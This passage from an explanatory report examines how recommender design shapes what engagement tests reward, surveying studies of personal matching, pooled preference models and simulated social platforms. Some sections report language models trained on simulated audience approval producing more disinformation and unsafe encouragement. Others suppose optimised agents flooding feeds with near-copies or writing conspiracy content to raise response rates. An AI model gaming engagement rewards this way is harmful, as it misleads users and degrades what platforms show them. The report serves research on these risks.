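Most of the examples so far have treated readers as interchangeable, which leaves out personal matching. Using a varied panel of personas doesn't fix this, because the test combines all their reactions into one result.

### A niche post and a plain post

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 100 of them chess enthusiasts. A post about a famous endgame would get a like from 40% of the enthusiasts and 2% of the other 900 users, or 5.8% overall. A plain post would get a like from 8% of everyone.

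| How users come to see the posts | Showings of niche post | Likes | Showings of plain post | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees both | 1,000 | 58 | 1,000 | 80 |
| One slot each, ranked by mean response | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| One slot each, ranked by each user's own response | 100 | 40 | 900 | 72 |

The niche post loses in an engagement test and disappears under a ranker that treats everyone alike. With matching, it gets 40 likes from 100 showings. A random 100 users would have given it 5.8 likes, and the other 34.2 come from the covariance between exposure and response. Bad matching can make that term negative. If the ranker picked 100 people with no interest in chess, the post would get two likes, 3.8 fewer than from a random 100.

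The plain post still gets more likes in total, so matching alone doesn't make the niche strategy better. Whether it is better depends on the competition. If ten equally good plain posts split the 900 other users evenly, each gets 7.2 likes, while the chess post keeps its 40 until someone else writes for the same enthusiasts.

Making the panel more diverse doesn't help the niche post. A random panel of 20 from this population would include two enthusiasts on average, and about one panel in eight would have none. If enthusiasts always choose the chess post and everyone else chooses the plain one, the chess post wins a majority in fewer than one panel in a million. With a larger panel, the chess post would be even less likely to win, because the panel would reflect the population more closely.

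### How much matching adds on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate the size of this effect at Netflix. They modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 films and series. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with one that shows everybody the most popular titles would cut viewing by 12%, and random recommendations would cut it by 16%.

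Those totals are modest because people also search for titles and would watch something anyway. Matching matters more for an individual title. Zielnicki and colleagues compare the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divide the difference into three parts. Selection, meaning that the first user was already more likely to watch the title, accounts for 51.3%. Targeting, the extra effect of a recommendation on the people Netflix picks, accounts for 41.9%. Exposure, the effect of recommending the title to an average user, accounts for only 6.8%, although it triples that user's chance of watching.

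Titles that appeal to a sizeable but specific group gain most from targeting, while very niche titles and those with broad appeal gain less. If posts behave like films, the best strategy under matching would be to serve a group like the chess enthusiasts rather than the smallest group available. Social media may differ, since new posts arrive constantly and the ranker knows little about each one. The estimates also depend on a model of viewers' choices, though its predictions of how people switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

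### What pooled comparisons reward

An engagement test doesn't have to count likes. Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which people pick the better of two outputs, and then fit one score to each output. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that output a beats output b is

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

where u is the score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what u measures when the people comparing have different tastes and the model has no information about who made each choice. They proved that it ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For a set A of outputs, this is

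BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The Borda count is therefore the average share of people who prefer an output to a randomly chosen alternative.

If the model predicted too low an average win rate for an output, raising that output's score would improve the fit. If it predicted too high a rate, lowering the score would. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that this proof requires unlimited comparisons and a model that is free to give any output any score. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise to outputs that nobody compared,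 so they only approximate this result.

A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. If every chess enthusiast liked the niche post, instead of 40% of them, its mean response would rise from 5.8% to 11.8%. That is above the plain post's 8%, so a test that counted likes would now favour the niche post. A test that pooled comparisons would still favour the plain post, because the same 900 people prefer it.

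Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of a more serious loss. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the information matters greatly to the minority who need it.

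Pooled comparisons and average ratings give the same order if, for example, people's deviations from the average rating are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. The chess post breaks this condition because opinions on it are sharply split, while everyone likes the plain post equally. More comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) starts from the same limitation and also uses how long people take to choose.

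Ignoring strong feelings also has advantages. The people with the most intense tastes may be fans of conspiracy theories rather than chess, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Majority votes, Borda counts and copies

El and Zou trained on majority winners without fitting a score. Halpern and colleagues note that taking majority votes before fitting scores leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head votes they win. El and Zou's method is closer to the Copeland rule than to a Borda count, though they compared only two posts per article.

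The voting rule can change which post wins. Suppose 11 of 20 personas rank a sensational post first, a sober one second and a dull one third, and the other nine rank them sober, dull, sensational. The sensational post beats each of the others by 11 to 9, so it wins under the Copeland rule. But on average 55% of personas prefer it to an alternative, compared with 72.5% for the sober post, so the sober post wins under the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which critics say can give bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. A ranker with personal matching would show the sensational post to the 11 personas who prefer it and the sober post to the other nine, so it would not need an overall winner.

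Near-copies can also distort a Borda count. In the chess example, 90% of users prefer the plain post. Suppose there are also nine slightly worse copies of the chess post, which everyone ranks just below the original. The chess post beats all nine copies and loses only to the plain post, so its average share rises to 91%, against 90% for the plain post. An optimised agent that produces many versions of one idea could change the scores without changing anyone's tastes. On a platform, the similarity rules described earlier would work against such copies.

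### When creators specialise

Matching makes it possible to earn a reward from a niche, but creators may still prefer to write for everyone. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, worked out when each happens. In their model, users and posts are lists of numbers, as in the embeddings used for candidate retrieval. The direction of a post's list is its genre and the length is its quality. The platform shows each user the post with the highest dot product, and a creator's profit is the number of users reached minus the cost of the post,

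cost = (quality)^β

where β is at least 1. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2.

Suppose half the users care only about chess and half only about cooking. A post with one unit of chess costs 1 to produce and appeals to half the users. A post with one unit of each appeals equally to both halves, but its vector has length √2, so it costs 2^(β/2). At β = 2, the combined post costs twice as much and can reach twice as many people, so the cost per user is the same. When β is above 2, specialising costs less per user.

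More generally, if θ is the angle between two equally large groups' tastes and quality is ordinary (Euclidean) length, creators can settle on a single genre only if β is no higher than

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

If β, which measures how quickly the cost of extra quality rises, is at or below a threshold, an equilibrium exists in which all creators cater to an average user, much as they would in a test with one generic panel. Above the threshold, every symmetric equilibrium has more than one genre. The threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common (tastes at 90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°. It is higher for groups with similar tastes because the same post can easily please them all, so creators gain from specialising only if the cost of extra quality rises very quickly.

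The number of creators has no effect on the threshold, so a crowded market does not by itself push creators into niches. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that competition drives profits to zero when all creators make the same genre, while specialists can keep some profit because fewer rivals compete for the same users.

These results assume that the platform knows every user's tastes perfectly and that each creator makes one item. Neither assumption fits an optimised agent well. A language model can write one post for chess fans and another for cooks with almost no extra effort, so it would probably write for separate niches even where the theory predicts a single genre. However, a platform that misjudges users' tastes will send some niche posts to the wrong people, which favours posts with broad appeal.

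### The two audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*

El and Zou repeated their experiments with 20 demographic profiles instead of the character biographies. Each profile gave only a person's age, sex, education level and income level, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The table compares the results for social media posts with the earlier results from the biographies.

| Model and training | Disinformation, biographies | Disinformation, demographics | Unsafe encouragement, biographies | Unsafe encouragement, demographics |
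|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 1.66% | 2.70% | 1.60% | 1.73% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% | 2.38% | 1.69% | 1.50% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 4.79% | 4.79% | 1.86% | 1.66% |
| Llama, untrained | 7.78% | 5.86% | 0.98% | 1.30% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.64% | 4.39% | 1.24% | 1.20% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.53% | 5.66% | 1.37% | 1.33% |
| Average relative change | +71.1% | +9.2% | +22.1% | −5.7% |

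The models learned to appeal to both audiences about equally well. With text feedback, the average excess win rate was 4.97 points for the biographies and 5.77 for the demographic profiles. But disinformation rose far more on average with the biographies, and unsafe encouragement rose with one audience and fell with the other.

El and Zou suggest that some kinds of harmful writing appeal to almost everyone, while the appeal of others depends on a reader's worldview and life experience, which the biographies include and the demographic profiles leave out. The results of their other tasks partly fit this explanation. Populist language in campaign statements increased with both audiences, by 9.8% with biographies and 19.3% with demographic profiles. Disinformation in those statements rose by 25.4% with biographies but did not change on average with demographic profiles.

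But part of the gap in the social media results doesn't come from the audience. The untrained models' rates differ between the two audiences, even though no audience had influenced these models and the post-writing instructions don't describe one. For Qwen, the counts are about 17 and 28 posts out of 1,024, a difference that could easily be chance. These small differences have a large effect on the reported percentage increases. Qwen with text feedback ended at 4.79% with both audiences, but El and Zou report this as a rise of 188.6% in one case and 77.4% in the other.

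Averaging each model's two untrained rates gives a fairer baseline. Disinformation then rises by an average of about 45% with biographies and 19% with demographic profiles. For unsafe encouragement, the changes become +11% and +3%, so they no longer have opposite signs. The choice of audience may still matter, especially for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, but these experiments are too small to show how much.

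Neither audience was matched to the posts. El and Zou drew the demographic attributes at random, and Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* judged the posts on the Quetta bombing only because she was on the panel. No ranker had predicted that she would care about Pakistan. A real feed would probably send such posts to people who follow Pakistani news. Swapping one unmatched panel for another can't show whether those people would be quicker to notice a wrong death toll or more easily moved by an exaggerated one.

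### When matching increases exposure to harmful content

Matching sends a conspiracy theory to people who enjoy it, just as it did with the harmless post in the niche-post example. Suppose the niche post instead makes a false claim, which 100 believers enjoy and 3% of the other 900 users would report. About 27 people report it if everyone sees it, but nobody does if only the believers see it. Matching can therefore increase the response to a harmful post while removing the penalty for reports.

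Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested whether closer matching moves such content up the list. They used the YouTube viewing histories of American adults. In earlier work, automated accounts had replayed these histories and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. The researchers kept 9,848 sessions from 97 people in which at least half of the ten most recently watched videos were about politics or society. Three language models then reordered the 30 recommendations to fit each person's recent viewing, using short summaries of the videos' transcripts.

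The main measure is the chance that a video of a given kind ranks above one of another kind, so 0.5 means no preference. The results below cover only right-leaning sessions, because the sample had too few left-leaning sessions for stable estimates. "Problematic" means conspiratorial or extreme.

| Ranking method | Videos sharing the user's politics | Problematic videos |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.48 |
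| Language models told to personalise | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.50, 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.69 | 0.68 |

All three language models moved videos that matched users' politics up the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved problematic videos up for users who had watched such material before. The problematic share of the top five places, weighted towards higher places, rose from 20% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no significant increase. It also refused almost every request in a separate test where it was explicitly instructed to favour partisan content, so Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards may have affected its rankings.

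Ranking by embedding similarity moved problematic videos up even more than the language models did, so the increase doesn't require a language model with political preferences. The history of someone who has watched conspiracy videos resembles other conspiracy videos, so any method that matches content to history will tend to find them.

Instructions to the model can counteract this. When Ghasemian and colleagues told the language models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos, the scores for problematic videos fell to between 0.24 and 0.43, below YouTube's own. The resulting ranking matched users' recent viewing less closely than the purely personalised one, but at least as closely as YouTube's.

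Human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the videos the classifier flagged as problematic, so some of the apparent increase may be strongly partisan content that is neither conspiratorial nor extreme. The study also measures only where videos rank. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so it doesn't show whether people would have responded to the videos.

The result doesn't contradict the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, because closer matching could mean that a conspiracy video is shown less often overall but more often to the people who choose such videos. An optimised agent rewarded per showing might stop writing conspiracy theories, while one rewarded for its response rate would have a reason to write more of them.

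### Do simulated users have tastes to match?

Matching helps only if users differ in ways that the ranker can predict, and language models acting as users may not differ enough. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, using Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, with topic forums where agents post and comment.

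Li and colleagues used ten weeks of data covering about 175,000 agents. They compared nine methods of predicting, from the first nine weeks, which new forums each active agent would join in the tenth. They scored each method by the share of an agent's new forums that appeared among ten recommendations.

| Method | Share of new forums found |
|---|---|
| Forums often visited by the same agents | 2.36% |
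| Most popular forums | 2.32% |
| Learned profile of each agent's tastes | 1.53% |
| Agent's description of itself | 0.11% |

On Moltbook, recommending the most popular forums worked about as well as any other method. Learning a profile of each agent's tastes did worse. Agents' descriptions of themselves, the closest thing on the site to a persona, were almost useless. An agent that said it was interested in cryptocurrency did not reliably join the forums about it, and adding the descriptions to the best method did not consistently improve it.

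A lack of data doesn't fully explain this. Even for agents with at least 100 posts and comments, the learned profiles found only 0.24% of new forums, compared with 0.84% for the method based on shared visitors. Li and colleagues suggest that many agents may behave alike because they run on the same few language models, and that agents without lasting memory can't develop interests as people do. They had no access to the agents' settings, so they couldn't test either explanation.

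The study had little chance of detecting personal taste. It excludes forums that an agent had already joined, which are probably the agent's favourites, and it has no record of which posts each agent saw. The agents' descriptions are also short, with a median of 33 characters, and over a third of active agents had none. The best method does use each agent's history, by recommending forums whose visitors overlap with those of the forums the agent has joined. It tended to place the first correct forum higher than the popularity list did, so the agents' behaviour may reflect some personal taste.

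Moltbook's agents also differ from El and Zou's audience judges, which had a persona's biography in the prompt each time they compared a pair of posts. A Moltbook description is a profile field that may have little influence on what the agent does. The Moltbook study is therefore a reason to check whether personas have stable tastes, but it doesn't prove that they lack them.

Simulated users can reproduce the average response of real users and still understate the effect of personal matching. Suppose simulated chess enthusiasts like the endgame post 12% of the time and other simulated users like it 5.1% of the time. The mean is 5.8%, the same as for the real users. But showing the post only to the enthusiasts gets 12 likes instead of 40, and the covariance term shrinks from 34.2 to 6.2. Researchers who added a ranker to such a test could wrongly conclude that matching hardly matters. To avoid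 this, they could first check whether a persona's past choices predict its later ones better than overall popularity does.

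## How simulated platforms build their recommenders

Researchers who want to add a ranker to an engagement test can look to simulated social networks, in which language-model agents post, follow accounts and react to what they see. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists two earlier simulations of X, S³ and HiSim, that have no ranker.

Two forerunners from 2023 included recommenders. RecAgent had only five agents, while Agent4Rec had 1,000, which responded to recommended films. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023), the Agent4Rec paper, describes such agents as imitating a recommender's users, with little focus on the recommender itself. Agent4Rec's agents chose films but did not make them, so no creator could adapt to what the ranker favoured.

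### The design of OASIS

OASIS can simulate up to a million agents that write posts for one another. One version imitates X and the other imitates Reddit.

The X version orders in-network posts by their number of likes. For out-of-network posts, it calculates a score for each post and agent:

score = R × F × S

R = ln[(271.8 − age) / 100]

F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1))

S is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, one of the post's text and one of the agent's profile and recent posts. Both come from TwHIN-BERT, a language model trained on more than 7 billion tweets.

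R is 1 for a new post and falls with age. F is 1 for any account with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for an account with a million. A new post by the larger account with a similarity of 0.4 therefore scores 0.8 and ranks above a new post by a small account with a similarity of 0.7. If age is measured in the simulator's three-minute time steps, recency matters less, because the experiments on X lasted at most 80 steps and a post's R is still 0.65 at that age.

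OASIS saves each agent's highest-scoring posts in a table and shows the agent a random sample from it. Every post in the table has the same chance of being shown, so a higher score helps a post only by getting it into the table.

OASIS's formula for out-of-network posts has no term for likes, so a post that strangers like is not shown to more strangers as a result, although their reposts can spread it to their own followers. An optimised agent could gain exposure by choosing popular topics or collecting followers, but better wording would help it much less than on X.

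OASIS also matches posts to agents differently from X. X's retrieval model learns from what users engage with, while OASIS's formula uses what agents write about themselves and in their posts. On Moltbook, agents' self-descriptions barely predicted which forums they joined. Self-descriptions may predict behaviour better in OASIS, which puts each agent's description in its prompt and tells the agent to act consistently with it.

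The Reddit version uses the hot score described earlier, which gives a post the same score for every agent. The score also counts dislikes, which could affect one of OASIS's experiments. To test whether agents follow the crowd, Yang and colleagues started some false posts with one dislike, some with one like and some with neither. Under the hot score, a post with one dislike ranks below every post without votes, so fewer agents would probably see it. Differences in how agents responded could come partly from which agents saw the post.

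Yang and colleagues compared the X version with the actual spread of 198 posts. Its error was around 30%, and its chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. They think the simplified recommender and user profiles are the likely cause.

The design was still in use in 2026, when Peng, Tian and colleagues adapted it in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* to imitate the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 agents. Each feed contains three posts from followed accounts and 4, 7, 15 or 30 others, which the recommender picks by recency and topic. They varied the feed's length to test how agents cope with longer feeds. But the share of posts from followed accounts also falls, from 43% in the shortest feed to 9% in the longest, so the experiment changes both the length of the feed and its mix of posts.

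### Feeds that ignore a post's content

Some simulators use much simpler feeds. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated an influence campaign in which 10 agents promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 others. At each step, an agent receives up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half drawn at random from all other accounts.

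Orlando and colleagues point out that real campaigns often re-share posts so that a recommender will count them as popular. Their own recommender ignores popularity, so this tactic can't work on it directly. An account can still gain exposure by attracting followers, or by posting more, because each post is another entry in the random draw. With only 50 agents, a feed of 100 posts may also include much of what everyone writes, leaving little for the recommender to filter out.

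*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) describes a recommender that chooses readers for each post instead of posts for each reader. In the main version, a post goes to everyone connected to its author, plus four other agents. The simulator chooses these four either by favouring agents who share many connections with the author or by combining closeness in the network with similarity of opinion. It reads the agents' opinions directly, whereas a real platform has to infer them from behaviour.

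Every post gets the same number of extra readers, so its author can't win a larger audience by writing differently. The agents only update their opinions and don't like or share posts, so researchers would have to add some form of engagement before using this simulator in an engagement test.

### Language models as rankers

Other simulators use a language model to judge which posts suit which agents. In *SimSpark*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) give the model a post and an agent's demographic details, and ask for a recommendation score from 1 to 10. The agent sees the post if the score passes a threshold that the researchers set. Posts by accounts the agent follows skip this step, as do posts by scripted accounts that represent influencers and advertisers.

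This design removes competition between posts. If ten times as many posts pass the threshold, the agent receives ten times as many, and no post loses exposure. It also needs many calls to the language model. If 100 agents each write one post, the model may have to produce as many as 9,900 scores.

In *MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the language model ranks posts against one another, which is closer to a real feed. The simulator starts with a pool of posts on users' general interests and on topics close to the event under study. It narrows the pool to fit the model's prompt, adds posts about the event, and has the model order them by relevance and quality. Agents can also find posts through search and through a separate feed of followed accounts.

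MIDSim shows an agent between one and five recommended posts at a time. If the agent receives them in order, the chance that it sees the post in position *l* is

α^(l − 1)

where Liu and colleagues set α between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.5, the agent always sees the first post, sees the second half the time and sees the fifth about 6% of the time. At 0.2, the second post's chance is 20% and the fifth's is only 0.16%. A small improvement in rank can therefore bring much more exposure, unlike in OASIS, where the order within the table makes no difference.

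### The biases of a language-model ranker

A language model that ranks posts adds its own biases to the ranking. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, studied these biases using posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pools of 100 posts and asked for the top ten. The models received only the text of each post, cut to 200 characters, and no information about its author, its likes or its reader.

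They used six prompts. One said only "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate engagement, inform people or start a debate. With 100 pools for each combination of model, platform and prompt, the experiment produced 5,400 top-ten lists. (The abstract reports 540,000 selections, but that is the number of posts the models considered.)

The prompt had a large effect on toxicity, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score of the chosen posts minus the average for the pool. Sentiment runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

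| Model | Toxicity, engagement prompt | Toxicity, informative prompt | Sentiment, engagement prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 | −0.153 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 | −0.134 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.028 | −0.055 | −0.027 |

The pools had an average toxicity of about 0.13, so Claude's choices were roughly twice as toxic as the pool average when it was prompted to select for engagement. The wording of the prompt therefore affects the ranking much as the weights in X's formula do, and researchers would need to choose it as carefully.

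Leaving the goal out of the prompt doesn't make the ranking neutral. The bare instruction to rank the posts raised the average polarisation score by 0.208, more than the engagement prompt did (0.157). Only the prompt about debate raised it more (0.231). Even the prompt asking for informative posts raised it by 0.149.

However, the polarisation score may mostly measure a post's subject. Pagan and colleagues used one model both to score polarisation and to classify topics, and each platform's average polarisation score was close to its share of posts about news and social concerns: 0.45 and 45% on X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. The rankers also selected more news and fewer posts about daily life, so they may just be selecting for posts about public affairs, including calm ones.

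The models also favoured left-leaning authors on X, although they could not see who had written each post. Another pair of language models had inferred the authors' politics from their profiles and posts. Left-leaning authors' share rose from 18% of the pool to 27% of the models' choices, while right-leaning authors' share fell from 43% to 39%. Pagan and colleagues describe this as inverting the platform's political composition, but right-leaning authors still outnumbered left-leaning ones. The prompt about going viral almost eliminated the bias.

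Some of these tendencies may be realistic. Twitter's ranker also showed angrier posts than a feed of the newest tweets did, so a simulated ranker that preferred only pleasant posts would imitate it poorly. But Pagan and colleagues did not compare the language models with a conventional recommender, so it is unclear whether the biases are too strong or too weak. Personalised rankers such as SimSpark's could also behave differently because their prompts describe the reader.

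Using one model as both ranker and audience judge would also count any bias it had twice. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the audit, simulated all of El and Zou's personas. If it ranked the posts too, any bias it had toward invented statistics would raise both the exposure of posts that contain them and the personas' response to those posts. The test would then overstate how much such posts gain from a ranker.

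### Recommenders that learn from behaviour

None of the recommenders described so far trains on agents' reactions. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, use one that does. Their graph attention network is a neural network that builds an embedding for each user and post from the users and posts connected to it, giving some connections more weight than others. If h_u is a user's embedding and h_i is a post's, the predicted probability of an interaction is

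P(interaction) = 1 / [1 + exp(−h_u · h_i)]

The network trains on equal numbers of real interactions and random user-post pairs with no interaction. It retrains every five time steps. Given one pair of each kind, it ranks the real interaction higher about 85% of the time. Without retraining, this falls to 71% by step 50 as users' connections and behaviour change. A fixed ranker could become outdated in the same way during a long engagement test, especially if an optimised agent keeps changing what it writes.

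The users in this simulation, however, follow simple rules instead of being run by language models, and each post is a list of 30 numbers that describe its topics. Koley and Digrajkar chose this design partly for cost, estimating that their 18 experimental settings would have cost about $50,000 with language-model agents of fidelity comparable to earlier work. They also wanted to change one feature of behaviour at a time, and editing a prompt can change several. The drawback for an engagement test is that the posts have no text, so users can't exaggerate a death toll or invent a quotation.

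In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) combine language-model agents with an adaptive system. They first train the agents on real users' social media behaviour. The recommender then shows each agent posts from accounts it follows, posts similar to its past activity and profile, and non-personalised trending posts.

PolicySim also gives each account an exposure probability, the chance that a post by that account passes the platform's filter. A low probability works like a demotion, but for the whole account, so accurate posts lose as much exposure as false ones.

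PolicySim adjusts the platform's policy with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different settings in different circumstances and moves towards those that earn more reward. Huang and colleagues base the reward on a goal for the platform, such as limiting misinformation or encouraging contact between people who disagree. The policy therefore adapts to that goal instead of to what each user responds to.

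Unicoon (2026) simulates "information cocoons". According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, it spreads posts through both a recommender and agents' connections, which change as the agents interact.

### Which ranking stages are missing

The table compares the main designs. A dash means that the published description includes no such rule.

| Simulator | Source of posts | What decides who sees them | Learns from behaviour? | Integrity rules | Diversity or repetition rules |
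|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, X version | Followed accounts and all others | Likes for followed accounts; recency, followers and text similarity for others | No | – | – |
| OASIS, Reddit version | All posts | Likes, dislikes and age | No | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues | Followed accounts and recommended posts | Recency and topic for recommended posts | No | – | – |
| Orlando and colleagues | Half followed, half from other accounts | Random draw for other accounts | No | – | – |
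| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Each new post | Connections, sometimes with similarity of opinion | No | – | – |
| SimSpark | Followed, scripted and other accounts | Language model's score for other accounts | No | – | – |
| MIDSim | Pool chosen by interest and topic | Language model's view of relevance and quality | No | Quality affects rank | No repeats of posts already seen |
| Koley and Digrajkar | Posts in the simulated network | Predicted interaction | Yes, retrains every five steps | – | Adjustable random exploration |
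| PolicySim | Followed accounts, personalised posts and headlines | Similarity to past activity and profile for personalised posts | Policy adapts to a chosen goal | Exposure probability for each account | – |

Most of these simulators include simple versions of candidate retrieval and scoring. Their scoring is much cruder than X's, which predicts dozens of separate actions for each user and post. Only Koley and Digrajkar's recommender learns to predict users' reactions, and it predicts a single kind of interaction.

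None of the nine designs predicts negative actions. OASIS's Reddit version subtracts dislikes that agents have already given but does not predict who will dislike a post. Agents in OASIS can also mute an account, but the X version's formula leaves out mutes. Koley and Digrajkar's "negative" examples are random pairs with no interaction, so the recommender can't distinguish a post that a user hated from one the user never saw.

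None of these simulators can penalise a post for the reports it is likely to draw, although a language-model ranker might still rank such a post lower. The simulators therefore probably overstate how much a platform like X rewards provocative posts.

Demotions are almost as rare. Only PolicySim has an explicit one. MIDSim's quality judgement could have a similar effect if the language model recognised a post as misleading, but the prompt also covers relevance, so researchers could not easily tell how much exposure a false post had lost because it was false.

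None of the nine designs penalises repeated authors or similar posts. In OASIS's X version, ten near-identical posts by one account would get almost the same score, and all ten could enter a reader's table. An agent trained in that setting could learn to flood the feed, a strategy that the real X makes less rewarding by penalising repeated authors.

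## What simulations show when the recommender changes

Researchers can test what a recommender does by switching it off or replacing it while keeping the agents, their connections and the starting posts the same. Most such experiments measure effects on viewers, such as how active they are or how far apart their opinions end up. Testing whether a recommender rewards engagement-optimised content requires measuring which posts gain from the change, because a feed can make everyone more active without helping one post at another's expense.

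### Removing the recommender from OASIS

Yang and colleagues switched off the recommender in OASIS and reran 28 of the 198 real cases they had used to test the simulator. Posts then travelled mainly from authors to their followers. Most stopped spreading early, typically after a single account with a large following had broadcast them. Some entertainment posts still spread well, because fans often follow one another. The researchers measured the simulation's error against each post's real spread, so the experiment doesn't show by what percentage spread fell.

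Without a recommender, a post's reach depends heavily on who follows its author and how closely those followers are connected. An optimised agent in that setting would gain more from building a following in a close-knit community than from improving the wording of its posts.

Yang and colleagues also kept the recommender but changed the language model that measures how closely a post matches an agent's interests. TwHIN-BERT and an ordinary version of BERT reproduced the real spread much better than a smaller general-purpose model. Only TwHIN-BERT connected Barry Allen with the Flash, his superhero identity. With a cruder model, a writer who wants to reach fans of the Flash has a reason to use the obvious keyword, even if every fan would understand the post without it.

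### How active agents are under different feeds

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of feeds. EASE divides a simulation into parts, such as the agents and the environment, so researchers can change one part at a time. The experiment simulates a small town's mayoral election. At each step, an active agent sees ten posts and can take actions such as liking, replying or writing its own post.

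Sarangi and colleagues compared three feeds. The chronological feed shows the ten newest posts from accounts the agent follows. The other two show the ten posts most similar to the agent's persona and its recent posts and likes. They differ only in the model used to measure similarity. One uses a general model and the other uses TwHIN, as OASIS does. The table gives the average number of actions per active agent per step over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the chronological feed.

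| Agents' model and setting | Chronological | General similarity | TwHIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, cap of 12 actions | 11.21 | 11.37 | 11.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, cap of 20 | 15.60 | 16.38 | 16.91* |
| with a mild prompt to be realistic | 16.13 | 17.35* | 16.81 |
| with a moderate prompt | 12.62 | 13.17 | 13.86 |
| with a strict prompt | 10.08 | 10.63 | 10.70 |
| with a strict prompt and reasoning first | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
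| Qwen3.5-9B, cap of 20 | 20.38 | 21.15 | 20.47 |
| with a strict prompt | 12.95 | 14.87* | 16.24* |
| with a strict prompt and reasoning first | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.27 |

When the agents were capped at 12 actions, they came close to the limit whichever feed they saw, so the action counts were similar. With a cap of 20, they took 8% more actions under TwHIN than under the chronological feed. But people don't usually take 17 actions on ten posts, as the agents did, so Sarangi and colleagues added prompts asking the agents to behave more realistically.

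They conclude that these prompts made the differences between feeds narrow or disappear. Their results only partly support this. Under the moderate prompt, TwHIN's lead was 1.24 actions, barely below the earlier 1.31, and slightly larger as a percentage. It was no longer statistically significant because the runs varied more. The lead disappeared only when the agents reasoned before acting, which cut their activity to about two actions each. With the larger model, TwHIN's lead under the strict prompt was 25%. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could have concluded that recommenders raise activity a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the setting.

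The prompts also changed what the agents did. When the smaller model reasoned first, new posts fell from 28% of its actions to 3%, and likes roughly doubled to 40%. In an engagement test that added up likes and replies, a prompt like this could change which posts score highest even if the ranker stayed the same.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post order, because the chronological feed draws only on followed accounts while the others select by similarity. It also counts actions per agent, not per post, so it can't show which posts received the extra activity. Sarangi and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of their method, not as a finding about real social media.

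### Larooij and Törnberg's minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple platform to test whether harmful patterns need a sophisticated recommender. Its 500 agents have personas based on an American election survey. At each of the 10,000 steps in a simulation, one randomly chosen agent may write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The main version uses GPT-4o-mini to make the agents' decisions, and two other models gave similar patterns.

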